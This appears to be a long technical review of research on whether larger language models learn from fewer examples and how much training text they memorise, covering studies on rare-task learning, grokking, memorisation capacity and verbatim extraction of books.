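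Lovelace and colleagues found a similar advantage with ordinary weight decay and no added text. A model with 2.2 billion parameters reached a loss of 2.88 after three passes over 500 million tokens. With the same amount of computation, a model with 700 million parameters made ten passes and reached a loss of 3.02. Most of that gap came from training the smaller model for too long. Its loss after five passes was 2.92, which reduces the larger model's advantage to about 0.04.

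Larger models also seem to gain more from each new piece of text when text is this scarce. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 100 to 400 million tokens, choosing the best weight decay for each. The difference in loss between the smallest and largest amounts of text grew with model size, whereas the 2022 formula implies that it should stay the same. Hiding random words in the training text, in addition to using strong weight decay, lowered the loss by 0.006 for the smallest model and by about 0.03 for the two largest. The larger models therefore still had more to gain from protection against overfitting, even with well-chosen weight decay.

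### The BabyLM challenge

BabyLM is a yearly contest to train the best language model on about as many words as a child encounters. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) limits the contest's two standard tracks to 10 million and 100 million words. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) reports that the rules allow at most ten epochs but do not limit computing power. Entrants can therefore use large models.

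Using a larger model has not been an obvious way to win the BabyLM Challenge. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that the most consistent gains in the first round came from changes to the design of the model, the training task and the preparation of the text, and from careful tuning. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports a strong correlation between an entry's score and the computing power used to train it. This is weak evidence about size, because computing power also rises with the number of passes over the text, and the entries differed in many other ways.

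The 2025 winner on 10 million words learned by filling in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. Xu and colleagues' results suggest one reason such a method might do well. With ordinary weight decay, a related model that fills in hidden words had a much lower loss than a standard model of the same size, 3.60 against 3.88. With strong weight decay, the losses were about the same, 3.48 against 3.42. Much of the apparent advantage of hiding words therefore came from reducing overfitting.

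### Are people efficient because their brains are large?

Bricken extrapolated the trend far beyond any size researchers have tested when he told Patel that models are still smaller than the brain. The figures in that conversation were about 2 trillion parameters for a large model and an estimated 30 to 300 trillion synapses (the connections between nerve cells) for a brain. If larger networks need fewer examples, a brain 15 to 150 times as large as a model should need fewer still. But Douglas conceded that there was no evidence of any model learning as efficiently as a person.

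Children learn language from far fewer words than large language models do. *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023) cites an estimate that children are exposed to 2 to 7 million words a year, which comes to between 26 and 91 million by age 13. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) gives about 100 million words by that age, compared with about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3. It describes the difference as three to four orders of magnitude, but its figures differ by a factor of 150,000, or slightly less after allowing for words that take up more than one token.

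The known learning curves fall far short of closing this gap. By the corrected 2022 formula, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens has a loss about 0.11 above the lowest possible. An infinitely large model would need about 460 billion tokens to match it. That is about 33 times fewer tokens, but still over 2,000 times Patel's estimate of 200 million for a person. The fivefold reduction in data that Kim and colleagues predict for their best method is also far too small. The formula may fail at such sizes, so this does not prove that a brain-sized model would learn slowly, but Bricken's argument holds only if larger models improve much faster than they have so far.

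The comparison of sizes is doubtful because a synapse is a living structure whose behaviour changes over time, while a parameter is a single number. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), the essayist Gwern Branwen uses a very loose estimate of 100 trillion "parameters" for the brain, and notes that many neuroscience findings suggest each one is worth thousands of a model's. That would make the brain far larger than Bricken supposed, which seems to support the argument. But Branwen finds it hard to believe that GPT-3, with about 0.1 trillion parameters, knows or does less than a hundred-thousandth of what a brain does. Part of the brain also handles movement, sight and bodily functions, which a language model doesn't have to learn.

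Differences between brains also cast doubt on the idea that people learn from few examples mainly because they have so many synapses. Branwen points out that brain volume has a real but surprisingly small effect on human intelligence, and that people can survive losing much of the brain early in life. If the idea were right, such losses should do more damage.

People and models also learn from different material. A child can see what the speech she hears refers to, ask questions, and find out whether she was understood. Bricken similarly told Patel that people get a lot of feedback at school and work, and that teachers break problems into small steps. A model in pre-training gets only the text, so it is hard to tell how much of the human advantage comes from the learner rather than the material.

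Branwen doubts that richer experience explains much. Most of what the senses take in is repetitive and predictable, and people born deaf or blind often have normal reasoning ability. Children can choose what they learn from, but they may watch the same video hundreds of times. The 2024 BabyLM contest offers a little support for this doubt. It included a track with pictures, and the organisers concluded that models still struggled to use them, though this result could equally reflect a weakness of the models.

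Branwen also notes that networks seem roughly as sample-efficient as people in narrow comparisons, such as learning a new task from a prompt or training on about as much language as a child encounters. This makes it more puzzling that pre-training takes so much text.

### Branwen's conjecture

Branwen proposes that people learn from little data because the brain is very large relative to the data it receives and makes unusually large adjustments as it learns. The essay suggests training networks with many trillions of parameters on a small, varied and heavily filtered dataset, with very large adjustments to the parameters. These would keep the network from settling into the nearest solution that fits the training data, which might rely mostly on memorisation, and "catapult" it towards one that generalises broadly. The network would perform badly until near the end of training and would remember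 few individual examples. The idea draws on double descent, the finding that error on held-out data can rise and then fall again as a network grows.

If this conjecture were right, it would combine Bricken's view with Karpathy's, since the best generaliser would be both enormous and bad at memorising. It would also fit the fact that adults remember almost nothing of their early childhood, although they learned a language then. But it is untested, and Branwen rates it "unlikely". The proposed test is to train multi-trillion-parameter models for relatively few steps, repeatedly raising and lowering the size of the adjustments to their weights, then test them on hard cases in arithmetic and in recognising small images.

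Kim and colleagues' experiment partly resembles Branwen's proposal. Their models were large for the amount of text, and strong weight decay made the larger ones generalise better. Runs with strong weight decay also looked worse than the others for most of training and overtook them only near the end. Other results count against the proposal. The best learning rate was lower for the two larger models than for the two smaller ones, and the loss levelled off as the models grew instead of dropping suddenly. But the models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, about a thousandth of the size Branwen has in mind.

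## Rare tasks that only larger models learn

In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues distinguish what a small model has not learned yet from what it would never learn from the same text. Small models have a higher loss floor, which suggests a permanent gap but does not show what they fail to learn. According to the paper, they fail to learn rare and complex tasks, sometimes even when they have enough capacity to do so.

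### Which features a narrow network keeps

The researchers started with a network simple enough to analyse exactly. It takes a list of 1,024 random numbers as input and is trained on 32 regression tasks, whose answers are quantities rather than categories. Each answer depends on a few particular combinations of the input numbers, which the paper calls features. A feature here is therefore part of the task, not a pattern of activity inside the network. All the tasks share one middle layer of N units, where N is the network's width. This layer reduces each input to N numbers, which the network uses to calculate its answers, so the layer can pass on at most N features.

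The most common task made up about 62% of the examples in most runs, and the rarest about 0.06%. Features differ in weight, which is how much the error on a task rises if the network lacks the feature. A feature's usefulness is its weight in a task multiplied by the task's frequency.

A network's lowest possible average error equals the total usefulness of the features it leaves out. A network of width N therefore does best by keeping the N most useful features.

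Suppose there are only two tasks. The common one makes up 90% of the examples and has two features, with weights of 1 and 0.5. The rare one makes up 10% and has a single feature with a weight of 1. The usefulness of the three features is 0.90, 0.45 and 0.10.

| Width | Features kept | Error on common task | Error on rare task | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First common | 0.5 | 1 | 0.55 |
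| 2 | Both common | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 3 | All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training lowers the average error, so at width 2 the network uses both units for the common task and learns nothing of the rare task, which needs only one unit. Learning the rare task would mean dropping the common task's second feature, which would raise the average error from 0.10 to 0.45. More examples from the same mixture would not change this, because the frequencies would stay the same.

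A complex task is at a disadvantage for a similar reason. Its weight is spread over many features, so each feature is less useful. When Huang and colleagues varied complexity as well as frequency, usefulness still predicted what a network learned, but frequency alone did not.

The rule also held when the researchers gave every task just one feature. A network of width N should then learn the N most common tasks, and networks of 17 widths did so almost exactly. To check whether narrow networks were just slow to learn, they extended runs at six widths from 100,000 training steps to a million. The networks did not improve on the tasks they had no room for.

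### How common tasks erase rare ones

The rule describes the result of training but not how training reaches it. Each training step moves the parameters in a direction set by the gradient. Gradient interference occurs when the change for one task undoes the change for another.

The smallest case is a network with one unit and two tasks. The unit can respond to the common task's feature, to the rare task's feature, or to a mixture of the two. A rare example tilts it slightly towards the rare task, and each common example then removes a little of the tilt. After G common examples, the fraction left is about

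e^(−2ηG)

where η is the size of a training step. If η is 0.01, 82% of the tilt is left after 10 common examples, about 13% after 100 and practically none after 1,000. With a second unit, the network can use one for each task. Learning the rare task then adds no error on the common one, so the common examples no longer push it back.

Huang and colleagues prove that in wider networks, the push can be at most proportional to the square root of the error remaining on the common tasks. If that error falls to a hundredth of its value, the greatest possible push falls to a tenth. A large network learns the common tasks almost completely and the push fades, but a small one always has some error left on them, so it stays in what they call an "update-and-forget loop".

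To test this, the researchers varied the gap between rare examples while keeping their overall frequency the same. They withheld the rare task for a set number of steps, then put all the missed examples into a single batch (the group of examples used for one training step). A batch of 512 examples would contain about 20 of the rarest task with a gap of 64 steps, and about 400 with a gap of 1,280 steps.

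Longer gaps harmed learning at every width, but much more in narrow networks, which learned some of the rare task from each batch and lost nearly all of it by the next. Wide networks kept enough to build on. Forgetting can explain this difference, but the usefulness rule cannot, because the rule depends only on overall frequency, which was the same throughout. Part of the harm may come from the researchers' cap on the size of each update, since 400 examples in one step may teach less than the same 400 spread over many. But the cap applied at every width, so it doesn't obviously explain why narrow networks were harmed more.

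In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that spare capacity also matters when a model moves on to new material. They trained small language models on English and Spanish, then continued with Spanish while penalising changes to the models' earlier predictions. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, but one trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve only by losing some of its English. Among models with the same pre-training loss, larger ones forgot less. Replay, which mixes earlier material into the new training, mattered more than size and mostly eliminated the forgetting.

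### Two invented tasks in ordinary text

Huang and colleagues then tested their account on OLMo, a family of language models with public training data and code. They trained versions with 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens. The models differed only in width, except for the smallest, which had fewer layers.

The researchers added two tasks to this text that it was unlikely to contain already. They picked 100 tokens at random and gave each a hidden value from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, two of these tokens are followed by a third that shows whether the first has the lower value. For instance, "address analyze pony" means that "address" has a lower value than "analyze", because "pony" stands for "true". In the modular addition task, the third token is the one whose value is the sum of the first two values, starting again from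 0 after 99.

Each task has 10,000 possible pairs. The models trained on half of them, and the researchers held out the other half for testing. Task frequency ranged from about 1,000 examples per batch down to one example every ten batches. At the lowest frequency, a model would see 5,000 examples over 50,000 batches, or each training pair about once.

Larger models learned the tasks at much lower frequencies than smaller ones did. They had a lower loss on the training pairs and answered more held-out pairs correctly. High accuracy on held-out pairs does not quite prove that a model has found the rule, because a random split leaves many held-out pairs that the model could answer by reversing a training pair, as with sums of two digits.

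Looking inside the models helps to rule out this shortcut. In a model that had learned the comparison task, the researchers found one direction in the first layer's activity that encoded each token's place in the secret order. When they replaced a token's value along that direction with another token's, the model's answer changed as the rule predicts in 96% of cases. For modular addition, they found regular wave patterns, which suit sums that wrap around to 0. Both kinds of structure were stronger in larger models and in models that saw the task more often, and their presence correlated closely with accuracy on held-out pairs.

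The results also help distinguish slow learning from never learning. Huang and colleagues compared how well models had learned the comparison task when they reached the same loss on general text. With about 10 to 100 examples per batch, all sizes followed roughly the same curve. Larger models moved along it faster, so size only made them more sample-efficient. With one example per batch, the smaller models left the curve one by one and their loss on the task levelled off, while the larger models continued to improve. Relative to the difficulty of the material, these runs were much shorter than the toy model's million steps, so they are weaker evidence that small language models would never learn the task.

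The researchers measured interference directly in runs that put 100 comparison examples into every hundredth batch. They scored how closely the direction of each update matched the direction that would best improve the task, with 1 meaning the same direction and 0 meaning unrelated directions. The part of the update that came from ordinary text scored 0.00008 on average in the model with 1 billion parameters, with a spread of 0.02, and 0.10 in the model with 20 million, with a spread of 0.09. Ordinary text was therefore moving the small model's task-related parameters around at random, while barely changing those of the larger model.

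When the researchers spread the same number of comparison examples over more frequent batches, the task loss was lower, as in the toy model. Once the gaps between these batches were short, shortening them further made almost no difference. Retention seems to matter only when the gap is long enough for a model to forget.

### Grokking

On modular addition, some models first memorised the training pairs and only later began to answer the held-out ones correctly. This delayed generalisation, called grokking, appeared only in the larger models and only at higher frequencies.

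Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) introduced the term in *Grokking*. They trained a small network on half of the table for modular division with the numbers 0 to 96. It answered the training half almost perfectly within 1,000 steps, but showed very little sign of generalising until 100,000 and took nearly a million to become as accurate on the held-out half. In between, its held-out loss rose and then fell, so anyone who stopped the run after 10,000 steps would have concluded that the network was overfitting.

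Power and colleagues' network also learned modular addition with only about 400,000 parameters, not counting those that represent the individual symbols, so grokking a modular sum does not in itself need a large model. But the network had only arithmetic to learn, while the OLMo models were learning everything else in their text at the same time. This supports the view that small models fail at rare tasks because of competition from the rest of the text, rather than because the rule is too big for them.

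It is less clear how common grokking is in ordinary pre-training. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) reports that it occurs locally, at different times for different data. But according to *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026), earlier evidence came from models tested after fine-tuning, so it is hard to tell whether pre-training alone produced the effect. That study avoids this by testing models' grammar at successive points in pre-training.

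### Why storing rare cases can help

Huang and colleagues conclude that memorisation can help a model generalise. A model that remembers what it learned from one rare example can combine it with what it learns from the next, until it has enough to find the rule. They cite Vitaly Feldman's argument that some memorisation is necessary for good predictions.

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) considers a system that sorts items into classes, such as one that sorts photographs into birds and other things. Each class contains many subgroups, such as photographs of one species from one angle. A few subgroups are common and many are rare, so a training set will contain some of them only once.

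If nothing else in the training set shows how to label the only example of a subgroup, the system has to memorise the label to get it right. With n training examples, memorising it will probably help with future cases if the subgroup makes up about 1/n of all cases. If the example is an outlier that will hardly ever recur, memorising it helps with almost no future cases. A single example isn't enough to distinguish these two situations, so the system has to memorise the outliers as well to avoid missing the useful examples.

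Feldman measures memorisation of an example by comparing a model trained on all the data with one trained without that example. The score is the first model's probability of giving the example's recorded label minus the second's. The misprint 3 + 4 = 8 would score close to 1 if a model learned it.

Failing to memorise training examples can substantially increase a system's error on new cases. In Feldman's numerical example there are 50,000 kinds of item and 50,000 training examples, and the frequency of each kind is proportional to 1 divided by its rank. About 17% of the training examples are the only one of their kind. Each of these that the system fails to fit adds about 0.47/n to its error on new cases, where n is the number of training examples. With ten classes, the lowest possible error is about 15%, and a system that does not fit these examples would have an error about 7 percentage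 points higher.

This supports part of what Huang and colleagues conclude. In Feldman's argument, a stored example helps with similar cases, even if the network never learns a general rule from it. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, come closer to showing how stored examples can help with dissimilar cases. They trained networks to add up the values of three pictured symbols, some of which appeared only once in training. Networks that had memorised these rare symbols could correctly add two of them together without having seen them in the same sum. Networks with strong weight decay, which prevented memorisation, did much worse. So did networks that processed the three pictures as one image, so memorisation was not enough without a suitable network design.

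The result for weight decay is compatible with Kim and colleagues' finding that strong weight decay helped larger models trained on little text, because a method that lowers the average loss may still harm performance on cases that occur only once.

It is also hard to call what Huang and colleagues observed memorisation, because their toy network got new random inputs at every step and so had no repeated items to store. Between rare examples, a wide network kept a partial version of the task's features, which is the beginning of the general pattern. The experiment shows that forgetting these partial features is harmful, but not that a model must store particular examples before it can generalise. The grokking runs come closer to showing that, since the models did memorise training pairs before they generalised, but this order doesn't prove that memorisation was necessary.

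### Showing the task more often

If a small model misses a task because the task is rare, the developer can raise that task's share of the training data. Huang and colleagues suggest that this may teach a particular skill more efficiently than making the model larger. In the two-task example, a network of width 2 would learn the rare task once it made up more than a third of the examples, but it would then drop the second feature of the common task. More generally, a model with no spare capacity will lose something else when it learns a task this way.

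In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found a similar threshold for facts. They mixed biographies of invented people into web text and trained models to recall details such as a person's birthplace. With 320,000 people, a model with 70 million parameters could recall almost none of these details when the biographies made up 25% of the text or less. Its accuracy began to rise steadily only above 30%. At 20%, training for 16 times as long did not help, although the model had trained on each biography about 3,000 times. They found similar thresholds in models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and when they replaced the biographies with exercises in calculating the slope of a line.

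Their explanation is similar to the usefulness rule. A model with limited capacity lowers its loss most by using each bit where it reduces error most, and below the threshold, that means learning web text. Biographies made up a fifth of the training text, but each fact was only a tiny part of it. Removing some biographies at random, so that the others appeared more often, made models remember significantly more biographies in total, as did adding shorter versions of the same facts.

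These findings partly support both sides of the dispute. Huang and colleagues agree with Bricken that room matters, but in their account a small model may have enough room to learn a rule and use that room for something more common instead. That is encouraging for Karpathy's idea of a small reasoning core, because developers could make reasoning common and trivia rare in the training data. But neither study tried to build such a core, which would have to learn many skills at once, all competing for the same units.

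Another limitation of the toy model is that its tasks use separate parts of the input, so learning one can never help with another. Real tasks overlap, so practice at common sums might help a model with rare ones instead of erasing what it has learned about them. Small models would then be at less of a disadvantage than in the toy model. The injected tasks have the same weakness, since their secret values are unrelated to what the tokens normally mean.

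The language-model experiment is small by current standards, with two artificial tasks and at most 4 billion parameters. It also used the same initial learning rate for every model, although Kim and colleagues found that smaller models did best with higher rates than larger ones, so the small models may have done worse than they could have. Huang and colleagues do not present interference as the only reason size helps. A wider network is also more likely to start with units that suit a rare task by chance, which would let it learn from fewer examples even if nothing were erased. Larger models do not always generalise better, and an experiment with invented categories had the opposite result.

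## How much and how fast larger models memorise

Memorising examples can help a model only if it has the capacity to store them. The cleanest way to measure that capacity is to train the model on random data. Such data contain no patterns, so the model can lower its loss only by memorising them.

### Capacity in bits

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on random sequences of 64 tokens. They drew each token with equal probability from a vocabulary of 2,048, so specifying a token takes 11 bits and specifying a sequence takes 704. After training, they calculated how many bits it would take to specify the same sequences using the model's predictions. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 50%, that token takes only 1 bit, so the model has stored the other 10. The total saving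 across the dataset is the amount the model has memorised.

This amount grew with the dataset until it reached a ceiling, which is the model's capacity. A model with 1.06 million parameters stopped at 3.75 million bits, equivalent to about 5,300 sequences. If it trained on 10,000 sequences, it could store only about half of their information. Capacity rose roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits each.

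Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so the models used little of the extra precision for storage. All these figures are lower bounds, because training may not find the most compact way to store the data.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 1 billion parameters could hold 3.6 billion bits, or 450 megabytes. The Pile, a public text collection used to train models of about this size, takes up 825 gigabytes, over 1,800 times as much. This ratio exaggerates the gap, because text is partly predictable and a model only needs to store what it can't predict. Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 formula gives a model of this size a loss of about 2.3 nats per token, or 3.3 bits, when trained on the Pile's roughly 325 billion tokens. The unpredictable part therefore adds up to about a trillion bits, 300 times what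 the model could hold even if it used every parameter for storage and none for grammar.

Patel's figure for Llama 3 falls from 0.07 bits per training token to less than 0.02 if each parameter has 3.6 usable bits instead of 16.

A model ten times as large can store ten times as much, but not necessarily a larger share of its training text. If its developers also give it ten times as much text, as Hoffmann and colleagues advise, the share stays about the same.

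### When the data exceed capacity

On random data, a model that has reached its capacity to memorise stores less of each sequence. With ordinary text, it can also learn patterns that many passages share.

To separate memorisation from generalisation on web text, Morris and colleagues compared each model with a reference model trained on much more text. If a passage takes 200 bits to encode with the reference model and 150 with the smaller model, they count the 50 bits saved as memorisation. Patterns that both models have learned cancel out. As the training set grew, the amount memorised rose until the model was about full, then fell as general patterns replaced the details of particular passages. Held-out loss started to improve only at that point. One theory they offer is that a model that can't store each passage separately has to share information between passages to save space. This is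 close to Karpathy's argument that people find patterns because they are bad at memorising.

A network can generalise even when it has room to store its whole training set. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained standard image classifiers on images with random labels. The networks learned the labels almost perfectly, which they could only do by memorising them. The same networks generalised well when trained on the correct labels. We therefore can't tell from a network's ability to memorise its training set whether it will generalise from data that contain a pattern.

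Belkin and colleagues found in 2019 that as a model grows, its held-out error can fall, rise, and then fall again, a pattern called double descent. The traditional view predicted only the first fall and the rise, which it attributed to overfitting. The error peaks when the model is just large enough to fit all its training examples. The usual explanation is that such a model can fit them in very few ways, so any noise in the data distorts its predictions. A larger model can fit the same examples in many ways, and training tends to find a smoother one.

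Morris and colleagues produced the same peak by keeping the model fixed and enlarging the dataset. Held-out loss got worse as the dataset approached the model's capacity and improved quickly once the dataset exceeded it. The model's capacity is 3.6 bits per parameter and text takes roughly 3 to 5 bits per token, so the dataset matches capacity at about one token per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter, and Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on over 200. Commercial models of every size are therefore well past the peak, and making one ten times as large would not let it store all its training data.

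The models that Kim and colleagues trained on 200 million tokens were close to the peak or on the other side of it. By the same arithmetic, the smallest had the capacity to memorise about half of what it couldn't predict in its training text, and the largest had five times the capacity it needed to memorise all of it. With strong weight decay, the largest still had the lowest held-out loss. Running out of capacity can push a model towards general patterns, but other things can too.

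### Why larger models need fewer repetitions

Greater capacity explains why a larger model can store more in total, but not why it would need fewer repetitions to store any one item. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, studied this with 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits each. They showed each sequence with a frequency proportional to 1 divided by its rank. Over a full run of their 12-layer models, the most common sequence appeared about 4 million times and the rarest about 40 times. They counted a sequence as memorised once the model correctly predicted 90% of its bits, each from the bits before it.

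The 12-layer models memorised about one sequence for every 100 parameters, and the single-layer models about one for every 200. At 100 bits per sequence, these rates give capacities of 1 bit and 0.5 bits per parameter. Capacity was proportional to size, as Morris and colleagues also found, but these figures are only a quarter to a seventh of theirs.

Differences in method can account for much of this gap. If a model can predict 80% of the bits in a 100-bit sequence, and its confidence matches its accuracy, it has stored about 28 bits. Morris and colleagues counted this partial memory, but Nguyen and colleagues counted it as zero. Nguyen and colleagues' threshold was also stricter than it looks. A model needs around 17 bits to single out one of 100,000 sequences and can do little better than guess until then, so even a perfectly stored rare sequence would score only about 90% to 92%. However,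 they credited a sequence just over the threshold with all 100 bits, though the model may have stored little more than half of them.

The models in Nguyen and colleagues' newer experiment also had less opportunity to fill their capacity. Morris and colleagues showed all sequences equally often, about 200,000 times each when there were 10,000 sequences. Nguyen and colleagues showed the rare sequences only dozens of times, and the loss was still falling when training ended. They also did not tune the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters. The higher figure is therefore closer to what a model can hold, and the lower one to what it reliably stores after limited training.

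Larger models reached the threshold after fewer showings of the same sequence. Nguyen and colleagues also found that rarer sequences needed fewer showings than common ones. In the 12-layer models, the number of showings needed fell as 1/k^0.7, where k is the sequence's rank, so a sequence ten times rarer needed a fifth as many. The models usually learned the rare sequences later, because those sequences came up less often, and by then the models had become better at memorising.

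The speed of this improvement follows from the exponent. If the amount a model stores per training step grows as t^b, where t is the number of steps, then b = 0.7/(1 − 0.7), or about 2.3. Doubling the length of training therefore makes the model store about five times as much per step. The exponent was the same for small and large models. The larger ones memorised faster because they kept improving after the smaller ones had levelled off.

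To check that practice was the cause, the researchers replaced all the sequences with new random ones after 40,000 steps. Accuracy dropped to chance, then recovered much faster than it had first risen. Nothing in the old sequences could help predict the new ones, so the models must have learned something about how to memorise. The largest single-layer model, with 57 million parameters, learned some of the new sequences after seeing them once, which it had not done before the switch.

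Nguyen and colleagues traced this skill to the different roles of the models' attention and feed-forward layers. Attention layers carry information from earlier tokens to the current position, and feed-forward layers process it there. The researchers combined the attention layers from the end of training with the feed-forward layers from just before the switch. The finished model had forgotten the first set of sequences, but the hybrid could predict them better than chance, so the old feed-forward layers still stored information about them. The attention layers had learned a more general ability to identify a sequence from its opening bits. Early in training, a simple classifier could use their output to tell 1,000 unfamiliar sequences apart with over 80% accuracy. Larger models pass more of this identifying information to the feed-forward layers, which the researchers think is why they are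 faster.

Fast memorisation is a form of sample efficiency. A model can't work out a person's birthplace from a general rule, so it can only learn it by storing it. If a larger model can do this after two mentions and a smaller one needs ten, the larger one will answer a newly worded question about the birthplace after fewer examples. For arbitrary facts like this, Bricken's claim that larger models need fewer examples and the claim that they store more can describe the same ability.

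### Reciting real text

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, tested verbatim memorisation in GPT-Neo, a family of models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile. They took roughly 500,000 passages, deliberately including many that appear often in the training text, and checked whether the models reproduced the last 50 tokens of each exactly. Within a family, larger models memorised two to five times as much as smaller ones. Each tenfold increase in size raised the share of passages recited by 19 percentage points.

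A larger model might also complete more passages because it is better at predicting text in general. To test this, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which were trained on a different collection of web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, and its larger versions did no better than its smaller ones. Most of what GPT-2 completed was predictable, such as number sequences and common phrases. The GPT-Neo models must therefore have memorised most of the passages they completed.

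Models also recite more when a passage is repeated more often in the training text and when the prompt is longer. They rarely recited passages that appeared only a few times. The largest model completed 33% of the passages after a prompt of 50 tokens and 65% after 450, so testing with a short prompt misses much of what a model has stored. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) found the same steady rise with size and repetition in models with about 0.1 to 6 billion parameters. For passages repeated 10 to 100 times, the small models memorised structurally complex text slightly more than simple text. The paper suggests that small models may memorise sequences they can't compress into a pattern, which fits Bricken's view of small models better than Karpathy's.

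Carlini and colleagues estimated that the 6-billion-parameter model had memorised at least 1% of the Pile. This fits the capacity figure, by which a model of that size could store about 2% of what it can't predict in the Pile. A model also need only store a passage once, even if it appears hundreds of times.

A model trained on a large set of text without duplicates may recite almost none of it from memory. Morris and colleagues removed duplicates from their web text and compared how often a model completed passages from its training set and from held-out text. With a small training set, the model could complete every training passage from the first 32 tokens. As the training set grew, that rate fell until it nearly equalled the rate for held-out passages, so a general ability to predict text could account for all the passages the model still completed. Even then, the model had stored some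 unusual passages. For example, a model with 20 million parameters, trained on mostly English text, could recite a line of Japanese from a single token.

### How fast models memorise text

In *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022), Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues measured how memorisation develops during training. They trained models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters on about 103 million tokens from Wikipedia and counted how often each model's top guess for the next token in the training text was right. Larger models needed fewer passes through the data to get 90% of tokens right. They had also memorised more of the training text by the time held-out loss began to rise, so earlier overfitting can't explain why they memorised faster.

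The measure mixes memorisation with generalisation, because a model can often guess the next token in text it has never seen. This matters most in the team's experiment with a much larger collection of about 39 billion tokens, where the models could not make repeated passes. Larger models reached a given accuracy after fewer updates in that experiment, but learning curves show that they also do so on text they have not memorised. Reaching 90% on the Wikipedia text is better evidence of memorisation, because models predict unseen text much less accurately than that. The smallest model may have been slow partly because it was close to its capacity, which at 3.6 bits per parameter was only about enough to store what it couldn't predict.

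Tirumala and colleagues also found that models memorised faster when each training passage began with a unique identification number. Part of the gain came from the extra vocabulary, which makes a model slightly larger, but using the numbers sped up memorisation further. This fits Nguyen and colleagues' explanation, since a unique number makes the passage that follows easy to recognise.

To measure forgetting, the team showed a model a batch of new text once and then went back to the usual training text. The model's accuracy on the batch fell quickly at first, then more slowly, and settled at a minimum that was higher for larger models. Repeating the batch raised the minimum a little, but spacing out the repetitions made almost no difference. Larger models would guess more of the batch's tokens correctly even without having seen it, so memory probably doesn't explain all of their advantage.

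### Whole books

The most striking examples of verbatim memorisation come from novels. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of pirated books that several developers have used for training. They moved through each book ten characters at a time. At each step they gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. This probability is tiny unless the model gives nearly every correct token a high probability. Even at 90% per token, the probability of producing all 50 is only 0.5%.

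The table shows the share of two novels that each model would reproduce in this way with at least 1% probability. All three models had trained on Books3.

| Model | Parameters | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 90.89% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 | 65 billion | 25.48% | 0.27% |
| Pythia | 12 billion | 0.40% | 0.34% |

The two Llama models are almost equally large, so size can't explain the difference between them. Meta's newer Llama models generally memorised more of particular books than its older ones of similar size. Counting any probability of at least 0.1% this time, Llama 3.1 memorised about 49% of *The Alchemist*, while DeepSeek and Qwen models of about the same size memorised only 4% to 6%. What a model was trained on, and how often, seems to matter at least as much as its size.

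The smallest model sometimes memorised the most of *Sandman Slim*. If we count only passages that a model had at least a 50% probability of reproducing, Pythia reproduced 0.26% of the book and Llama 3.1 0.12%. Larger models still generally memorised more. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, for instance, memorised far more of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* than the 8-billion version. *RECAP* (2025) reports a similar pattern for OpenAI's models. GPT-4.1 reproduced copyrighted text more closely than the smaller GPT-4.1 Nano, though their training data may also differ.

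Cooper and colleagues then tried to extract *Harry Potter* in one go. They gave Llama 3.1 the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and fed its own output back to it, adding only chapter headings where it stopped. It produced nearly the entire novel, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. This was an extreme case, as on average the same model had memorised only about 0.6% of the passages in Books3. As a check on the method, the researchers tested Llama models on books published after the models were trained, and extracted only copyright notices and popular quotations.

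Counting only exact matches makes memorisation look rarer than it is. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) also counted continuations that differ from the original by a few tokens. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, this raised the share of extractable Wikipedia passages from 1.42% to 2.57%.

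### Why larger models forget less

*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (September 2026) investigates why larger models retain text better. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues examined Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters at successive points in training. For each size, they chose 64 passages that the finished model could recite and 64 that it couldn't. They then simulated training updates and divided each update's effect on a passage into the parts that came from the passage itself, from other text and from weight decay.

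Training on a passage improved the model's prediction of that passage more directly when the model could later recite it. For memorised passages that appeared more than five times in the training text, training on other text and weight decay kept undoing this gain between showings, especially in the lower layers, so the model needed the repetitions to restore it. Memorised passages that appeared five times or fewer lost little of the gain, which may be why the model could keep them without much repetition.

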